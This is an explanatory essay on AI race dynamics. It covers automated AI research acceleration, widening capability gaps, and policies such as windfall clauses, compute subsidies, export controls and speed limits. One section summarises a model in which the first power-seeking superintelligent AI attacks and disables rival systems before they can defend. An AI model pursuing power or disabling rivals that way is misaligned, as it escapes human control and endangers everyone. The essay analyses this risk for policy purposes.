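Most companies that trail the leader in AI are a few months behind, which is a modest gap at the current pace of progress. The gap could become large if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. A better model would speed up research, which would produce a still better model, and the first company to start this loop would be the first to benefit.

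Engineers at AI companies already use AI to write code, so some of this feedback exists today. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for a stronger case, in which progress keeps getting faster even if the company adds no staff or chips. Better AI can do more research, but further improvements also become harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the extra research more than makes up for the extra difficulty.

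### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In the simplest case, AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the return to software research, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles (Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*). Progress speeds up if the return is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

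Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the research effort available. If the return is 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the one before, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If the return is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research, so it takes twice as long. The returns in the table are assumptions.

| Return to research | Months taken by the first four doublings | Result |
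|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress slows |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress is steady |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Progress accelerates |

In the last row, the doublings become so short that efficiency would in theory be infinite after 41 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this kind of growth is impossible unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A lab has to train and test a new model before the model can do research. If that always takes at least three months, progress can still be faster than exponential, but efficiency stays finite.

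In practice, people and experiments still limit research, so doubling efficiency doesn't double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by multiplying three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They assume a return of 1, based on the rough estimates of progress and effort discussed earlier. A 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to their fitted slope. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent.

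### How close are the labs?

Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at no more than about 9 percent per point on the index. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If they gained nothing from AI in early 2025, their productivity rose fourfold while the index rose 16 points, or 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. The survey also covers only people's work, which is one part of research. If that work counts for a third of research effort, as its share of costs suggests, making it four times as productive raises total effort by about 3 percent per point.

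The 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the most recent points may have been worth more than the 15 percent threshold. If the first 8 points brought no gain and the last 8 brought all of it, each of the last 8 was worth 19 percent. The threshold is also uncertain. It falls to about 7 percent at a return of 2.1, which follows from Epoch AI's preferred rate of progress if research effort triples every year, and rises to about 22 percent at a return of 0.7.

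Two of the paper's authors called its calibration "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They are least certain about how better models affect the pace of research, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

AI companies have published other signs that AI is taking over more of their research. The companies reported all of these figures themselves.

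| Company | Measure | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Lines of code added per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | How often its model makes better research decisions than people | 50% for models from 2025, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
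| OpenAI | Share of research computing used by AI that writes code internally | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |

None of these figures measures how fast research is advancing. Engineers can add more code without making better discoveries. OpenAI's 100-fold rise must have started from a share of 1 percent or less, since no share can exceed 100 percent. The current share may still be small. Anthropic used its own models to judge how much work Claude leads, and people still supervise that work.

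AI may do a large share of research work and still speed it up only a little. If AI completed 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 35 percent faster. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding in September 2026 that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration.

Evidence from outside the leading labs is weaker still. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an earlier study in which AI slowed software engineers. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing power with efficiency, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8 percent.

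### How a constant lag becomes a wider gap

If research does accelerate, a follower can fall much further behind in capability without falling further behind in time. Suppose Lab B is always three months behind Lab A. If progress speeds up tenfold, those three months contain as much progress as 30 months did before. If software efficiency tripled every year before the speedup, Lab A's software would go from 1.3 times as efficient as Lab B's to about 16 times as efficient.

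The next table uses the earlier example. Both labs follow the same path once AI takes over their research, but Lab B starts three months later. Each figure is Lab A's software efficiency divided by Lab B's.

| Months since Lab A started | Return of 0.5 | Return of 1 | Return of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.62 |
| 38 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 16.7 |

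With a return of 2, almost all the widening happens in the last few months. An observer at month 30 would see a 62 percent lead and might conclude that the labs were still close.

The wide gap may not last. Lab B still reaches every level three months after Lab A, so if progress stops because both labs run into the same limit, Lab B catches up three months later. Some limits may be near. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs chips at half their maximum speed, so improvements can at most double its speed. AI might also improve only part of what a lab does. If two necessary processes each use half of a lab's computing power and AI can improve only one, total efficiency can at most double.

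### Does a wider gap make the race more decisive?

Acceleration can make the bigger spender more likely to finish first by leaving less time for luck to reverse the order. A wide gap on a particular date doesn't by itself make the bigger spender more likely to win.

Suppose the last stage before transformative AI takes 30 months at the old pace, and Lab A begins it three months before Lab B because it spends more. At that pace, a 10 percent delay at Lab A erases its lead. If the stage goes ten times as fast, it takes three months. Lab A then finishes just as Lab B begins, and only a 100 percent delay would let Lab B catch up.

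The table gives Lab A's chance of finishing first if luck in the last stage follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 percent of the stage's length. In the second row, Lab A's head start also varies, with an average of three months and a standard deviation of a year. All these values are illustrative assumptions.

| Lab A's head start | Old pace | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three months | 64% | Over 99% |
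| Three months on average, but very uncertain | 58% | 60% |

Acceleration therefore makes spending much more decisive if labs' progress towards automated research is predictable. If luck mostly determines which lab automates research first, acceleration hardly changes the bigger spender's odds, but it makes the lucky lab's lead harder to reverse.

Copying also weakens the effect. If Lab B copies enough of Lab A's work to start the last stage two weeks behind, Lab A's chance of winning at the faster pace drops from over 99 percent to 72 percent. Copying may be harder if the leader keeps its best model for its own research. But stealing that model would be worth more, since a copy a month old would contain ten months of progress at the old pace.

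Copying could also speed up the whole field. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) extends a model of the feedback loop to several organisations and finds that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying for the field even when it isn't for any one organisation. Suppose the product in the condition above is 0.7 for each of two labs working alone, and each lab's improvements also add 0.4 to the other's loop. The total is then 1.1 for each lab, so progress accelerates at both and neither pulls away.

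### Would a lead grow or fade?

Whether the winner stays ahead depends on what happens after AI enters the wider economy. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower. The leader starts with better AI, uses more of it and has more chips to run it on. Sytsma asks when these gaps close by themselves and when they reinforce each other.

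If chips are plentiful, two equations describe the main feedback, with gaps measured as logarithms of the ratio between the blocs:

yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + β × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = d × deployment gap + ρ × technology gap

Deployment is how much of the economy uses AI. The numbers a and d are negative if the gaps tend to close, for example because the follower copies the leader's technology. β is how much a bloc's technology improves through use, and ρ is how much better technology increases use. If a and d are both negative, a lead still grows when

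β × ρ > a × d

Suppose a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. The right side is then 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left side is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the lead grows. Sytsma calls this a flywheel, and it can work even if AI does no AI research. If AI improves itself enough to push a above zero, any lead grows for as long as chips are plentiful.

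A chip shortage slows the leader down, but it can also protect the lead. The leader's higher income pays for more chips, which let it use more AI, and that use improves its technology. If this loop is strong enough, the follower can't afford to catch up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months and randomly chosen values for most other quantities. In about 21 percent, the gaps tended to close. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest, the gaps tended to widen, but the leader's income stayed below 100 times the follower's over that period.

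These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The simulations drew *a* from between −0.3 and 0.5, with every value equally likely, so the technology gap was set to feed its own growth in about 62 percent of runs. Those runs produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 other runs produced one.

The top of that range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma takes the pace of software progress from Eth and Davidson, equal to doubling computing power every six months, and assumes that automated research makes it four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speedup. If followers could copy nearly all of the speedup, a would be close to zero or negative.

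The length of the head start mattered less than the feedback. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of simulations with 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 percent. The share in which gaps tended to close stayed at about 20 percent.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. A medium-strength package of measures to slow the leader's research and limit its chips prevented 6 percent of the 100-fold gaps when AI was improving itself, and about two-thirds when it was not. Once the technology gap causes its own growth, cutting the leader's income or use of AI does little to keep the gap from widening.

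The strongest reason to expect leads to fade is that earlier general-purpose technologies spread as rivals invested and imitated the leader. Sytsma's equations may understate this tendency, because they assume that the forces closing a gap grow only in proportion to its size. Sytsma acknowledges that if followers tried harder as they fell further behind, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a large but finite gap.

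But earlier technologies spread over years. Sytsma cites estimates that smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent adoption and that a new chip factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build. Gan's takeoff lasts 18 months. If that is realistic, a follower short of chips could not build a factory in time and would have to rely on copying software, which can be much faster.

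The model also leaves out alliances, political reactions and AI that its owners can't control. It starts with a leader already in place, so its results are about how long a lead lasts, not how strongly spending affects who gets the lead.

### Could the leader attack before a rival can defend?

A temporary lead can have permanent effects if the leader uses it to disable its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this possibility in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the question of whether one superintelligent AI system or several will shape the future. They assume that the first powerful AI system seeks power, knows it is first, and will attack potential rivals as soon as it can. The second system prepares a defence once it is capable enough. The attack succeeds if

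attack time < lag + defence time

where attack time and defence time are how long each side needs to prepare. This is another contest success function, but it compares times instead of budgets and leaves nothing to chance. The time that a system takes to become powerful drops out, because they assume that it is the same for both.

A constant lag also becomes more dangerous as AI speeds up preparation for attack and defence. Suppose an attack takes ten months to prepare, a defence takes two, and the defender starts three months after the attacker. The defence is ready after five months, so the defender survives. If better AI makes both preparations ten times as fast but the lag stays at three months, the attack is ready after one month and the defence after 3.2, so the attacker wins.

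When the times are uncertain, the formula gives the probability that the first system wins. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the first system is almost certain to win because the lag averages 60 units of time, while attack takes 6 and defence takes 3. In another, the lag averages 15, attack takes 30 and defence takes 3, so the first system has about a 0.3 percent chance of winning. They chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them.

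They tentatively expect the first system to have the advantage. In cyberwarfare, an attacker needs to find only one weakness the defender has missed, so attack is easier when both sides invest little. With more investment, the defender may find nearly all the weaknesses, and the advantage can shift to defence. They also expect a shorter lag if more organisations are trying to build such systems. More rivals could therefore make it harder for one system to take over, although in the models of Gan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more rivals make the race more dangerous.

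The model counts only defences that the second AI system builds after it becomes powerful. A country with nuclear weapons can already threaten retaliation, and people might detect and shut down the first system before it attacks. An attack that disables a rival's data centres for a month would also not be the permanent defeat the model requires. So a lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can also overcome these existing defences, and the draft's formula includes no time for that.

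## Which policies depend on how strongly spending decides the race?

Governments and companies can try to make a race safer by changing what the winner gets, what safety or computing power costs, how far apart the rivals are, or how fast they may go. Several of these policies work well at one level of decisiveness and badly at another. Of the papers that model them, only Gan's varies decisiveness. For most of the policies in the other papers, the earlier formulas give a rough idea of how decisiveness changes the effect. The examples that use those formulas have illustrative numbers.

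### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for reasons of fairness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) argues that the clause could also make the race safer, because a company would lose less by coming second.

The clause changes the prize but not how strongly spending decides the race. Suppose a safe win is worth 1 to a company and a rival's safe win is worth 0.1, which is an enmity of 0.9. Both companies pledge half of any windfall, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The company's own safe win is now worth 0.9 to it, and a rival's is worth 0.45. Because a rival's safe win is worth half as much as its own, the company behaves as if enmity were 0.5.

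Bova and colleagues use Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the best performer always wins and the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity. With a gap of 0.45, the pledge raises the leader's safety level from 0.5 to 0.9 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 percent. Both companies are better off, even though they give away half the windfall. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81, and the laggard's from 0.05 to about 0.41.

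This depends on companies caring where the money goes. If they value a donated dollar at 20 cents, the leader's safety level rises only to 0.6. If donations are worth nothing to them, the pledge shrinks the value of winning and losing in the same proportion, and no company becomes more careful.

The model doesn't cover races in which luck affects who wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula for equal teams covers some of them. At a decisiveness (m) of 5, pledging half the windfall cuts the chance of disaster from 56 to 20 percent. At m = 50, it cuts the chance only from 96 to 92 percent, because a team can still win the whole remaining prize by giving up a tiny amount of safety. A windfall clause therefore does little to make a very decisive race between close rivals safer unless they pledge nearly all of the windfall.

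Bova and colleagues suggest getting companies to join by having the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. They find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. Enforcing the clause is harder, because a company that controls transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### When safer technology leads to more risk-taking

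Safety research makes precautions cheaper, but a competitor may use the savings to go faster. This is called risk compensation. It also happens with seat belts and bicycle helmets, though it usually cancels only part of their benefit. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) presents an interactive model in which competition can cancel the entire benefit of safety research.

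The research group Modeling Cooperation, which built the app with Trager, explains the process with a curve that shows the best performance available at each level of safety. A breakthrough makes every system on the curve safer. Companies then move along the curve to a riskier system with better performance, and may end up as unsafe as before. They stop at the performance boundary, where more performance costs more than it is worth. Companies at this boundary can't trade extra safety for performance, so a breakthrough reduces the danger.

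The formula for equal teams shows how this might depend on decisiveness. Suppose a breakthrough adds 0.3 to every system's safety level, up to the maximum of 1, without reducing performance. The table gives the chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.9 and includes the windfall clause for comparison.

| Decisiveness m | No policy | Half the windfall pledged | Free safety gain of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
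| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 56% | 20% | 56% |
| 10 | 78% | 60% | 70% |
| 20 | 89% | 80% | 70% |
| 50 | 96% | 92% | 70% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% | 70% |

At m = 5, each team would choose a safety level of 0.44 without the breakthrough. With it, each team gets 0.3 without any effort, drops most of its own precautions and ends up at 0.44 again. At m = 50, the teams were taking almost no precautions before the breakthrough, so they have almost none to drop and keep most of the gain. Modeling Cooperation similarly concludes from the app that safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety.

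Risk compensation also depends on the kind of breakthrough. If a breakthrough halves the performance lost to each precaution, instead of providing some safety with no loss of performance, the formula implies that equal teams give up as much performance as before and become twice as safe, up to the maximum. In the app, a breakthrough can also raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires a particular formula for who wins and a breakthrough that works at every level of performance.

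In Gan's model, labs respond to more productive safety research by speeding up, which cancels part of the safety gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But labs raise the share of computing power they put into research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent.

### Changing the price of computing power

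A government can tax or subsidise computing power, and a cloud company can offer some labs a discount. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a lab avoids causing a disaster, so a safety of 4 means an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponents α and β measure how much each kind of spending achieves. The exponent θ, the safety-performance tradeoff, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all labs' combined performance.

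When the labs are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ × β is greater than α. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper compute leads a lab to buy four times as much of both kinds, which doubles its performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80 to 85 percent, because the extra safety work more than makes up for the extra difficulty. If θ is 2, the chance falls to 67 percent.

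Jensen and colleagues never vary how strongly performance affects who wins. Adding an exponent on performance to their contest formula and solving the equations shows that, for two equal labs, greater decisiveness shifts computing power towards performance but doesn't change the point at which a higher price starts to help. That point depends only on what happens to safety when labs scale up both kinds of spending. Stronger returns to compute (a higher β) make the race more decisive and also make a high price more likely to help.

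A large enough subsidy for a single lab can make the race almost perfectly safe, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend its cheap computing power on safety. Jensen and colleagues warn that this isn't strictly true if labs value better performance for its own sake. A small subsidy, however, can make the race more dangerous.

A government that wants to help a safe lab win should need a much smaller subsidy when spending is more decisive. Suppose the safe lab and its rival spend the same amount on performance, and the government wants the safe lab to have a 90 percent chance of winning. By the ratio formula, the safe lab would have to pay 1/81 of its rival's price for computing power at r = 0.5, 1/9 at r = 1 and 1/3 at r = 2.

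Which lab to subsidise, if either, depends partly on how strongly safety trades off against performance. In simulations where one lab is twice as productive, it is better to give a half-price subsidy to that lab than to its rival if the tradeoff is fairly strong, because a bigger lead lets it be careful. If the tradeoff is very strong, subsidising neither lab is better still. If the tradeoff is weak and any lab can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the weaker lab, which would otherwise cut corners to keep up.

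Subsidising the more safety-conscious lab can also backfire. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the lab that believes safety is harder to achieve is better only when its rival is far more complacent. If the labs differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, helping the less worried one is often better, because the worried lab won't give up much safety to compete and the other feels less pressure once it has an advantage. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them.

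### Sharing knowledge to keep a laggard out

A leader can instead try to remove its rival's reason to race. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one. The gap between them stays the same, and the leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, for itself. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes for good.

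In one example, a side that does research has a 40 percent chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery at the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being transformative AI. The deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. At one behind, the laggard would rather race, and at three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing. Under the model's rules, the laggard's chance of winning a race is about 35 percent from one discovery behind, 24 percent from two and 17 percent from three. For the deal to work, that chance must be high enough to worry the leader but low enough that the laggard prefers the deal to a race.

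Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It applies when ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable and the stakes of who gets transformative AI are high. If ordinary advances are worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out with or without a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap is large enough to prevent a race. Lower stakes can also prevent a deal. In the example, when losing is a quarter as bad, the leader never shares because it has too little to fear from a race.

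The model has no parameter for decisiveness, and each side can only do research or not, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a bigger budget. But decisiveness should affect how large the gap between the two sides must be for a sharing deal to work. If luck gives even a distant laggard a good chance of winning, the leader has to be further ahead before the laggard will accept a deal. The leader may have little reason to worry about a laggard even slightly behind if luck hardly matters. It might still share to prevent accidents, since in the model a laggard that races can harm both sides.

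Sharing knowledge can persuade the laggard to stop racing where offering money would fail. If the leader pays money, the gap grows until the laggard is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader breaks the deal. Stafford and Trager also find deals that hold when the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research in secret, if transformative AI is far off or accidents are harmful enough.

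Their real-world case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. States without the bomb objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, and some of them could have built one within years. The final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. The historian Stafford and Trager cite against their reading argues that the United States wasn't committed to providing this help when it ratified the treaty. Some studies also found that states that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Sharing AI could carry the same risk, especially if a laggard needs the knowledge behind ordinary systems to build transformative AI.

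### Export controls

A leading country can also try to widen the gap by refusing to sell advanced chips to a rival. Stafford and Trager treat a decision not to impose export controls as a form of sharing, but don't model the controls separately. The ratio formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. The table shows how the leader's chance of winning changes when controls reduce the rival's computing power, assuming computing power is the only input.

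| Decisiveness r | Rival falls from equal to half | Rival falls from half to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% to 59% | 59% to 76% |
| 1 | 50% to 67% | 67% to 91% |
| 2 | 50% to 80% | 80% to 99% |
| 4 | 50% to 94% | 94% to over 99% |

When the leader and its rival have equal computing power, controls help the leader more as computing power becomes more decisive. A leader that already has twice its rival's computing power gains most from controls at a moderate r. At r = 4 it would probably win without them, so controls would mainly lengthen its lead.

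The case for controls is strongest if Anthropic is right that computing power matters most. Chips would also remain useful to the leader after a leak, because a rival that steals or imitates a model still needs chips to run it widely. If AI takes over AI research, the rival would also need chips to run its AI researchers.

One argument against chip controls is that a follower needs its own computing power only for the work it can't copy, so controls may have less effect on who finishes first than the table implies. Smuggled and rented chips also weaken the controls, and a country that can't buy chips has more reason to make its own.

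Controls can also make a race more dangerous, even if they work. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a wider gap that both sides can see makes the race safer when decisiveness is high, but slightly more dangerous when it is low. Controls may also make the rival more hostile. If they widened the gap from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model would fall from 0.5 to 0.44. A wider gap could also end the leader's interest in a knowledge-sharing deal, though the leader could offer to lift its controls as part of one.

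### Limiting everyone's speed

A common rule would hold every lab's research to the same pace. The table shows how the rule's benefit in Gan's model depends on the contest sensitivity, the model's counterpart of decisiveness. The last column, calculated from Gan's formula, shows how much a lab's expected reward rises if it secretly arrives one month early while the others obey the rule.

| Contest sensitivity | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common rule | Gain from cheating by one month |
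|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12% | 6% | 0.25% |
| Half the baseline | 49% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Baseline | 75% | 6% | 2.75% |
| Twice the baseline | 81% | 6% | 5.25% |

The rule does the most good when the race is most sensitive to spending, but labs also gain the most from cheating in those races. At the baseline, a lab that cheats by a month gains 2.75 percent and faces only about 0.08 percent in extra danger. Inspectors would therefore have to be most reliable in the races where the rule matters most.

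If one lab alone slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they put into research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as the one the common rule achieves. A milder rule that delays the end of takeoff by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent.

The most important objection is to Gan's assumption that safety researchers would learn at a steady rate during the extra time, whatever the capability of the systems they study. If they learned nothing, delay would only add months of living with dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. The benefit of delay would also shrink if researchers could learn to control more capable systems only by studying them.

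Gan's rule also serves only the labs' joint interest. The calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting years for better AI. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, and counting that harm would favor more caution. A rule for domestic labs wouldn't bind foreign ones. An agreement among competitors to slow their research could also raise antitrust problems, although Gan distinguishes limits on research from agreements on prices.

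Immediate publication slows the race to the same pace through a different mechanism. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead of the others. Each lab's work also makes every lab's systems more dangerous, so a lab that speeds up bears the full increase in danger instead of a third of it. Like the common rule, publication therefore matters more when spending decides the race more strongly.

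In practice, a lab has a strong incentive to hold back its best findings. By publishing them six months late, it can keep a six-month lead, which at the baseline multiplies its odds of beating a rival by about 1.6. Gan acknowledges this problem and points out that foreign rivals could read the findings too. Open publication could also help people who want to misuse AI, but the model covers only the danger of losing control of it.

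### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

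The accord also has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before by arriving early. This holds at any contest sensitivity above zero, since the accord changes neither the prize nor the odds.

The audits could still make the race safer. If they led every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It wouldn't fall further because labs would put all their remaining computing power into research. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the chance to about 4 percent.

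Gan's conclusion depends on the assumption that audits don't affect how fast labs move. But a company that has to fix a serious problem may delay a training run or a release, so strict auditors could slow the labs even without a formal speed limit. Audits could also help labs trust each other, and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms may hold back when they can see their rivals doing the same. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a lab may not learn whether its rivals have slowed down.
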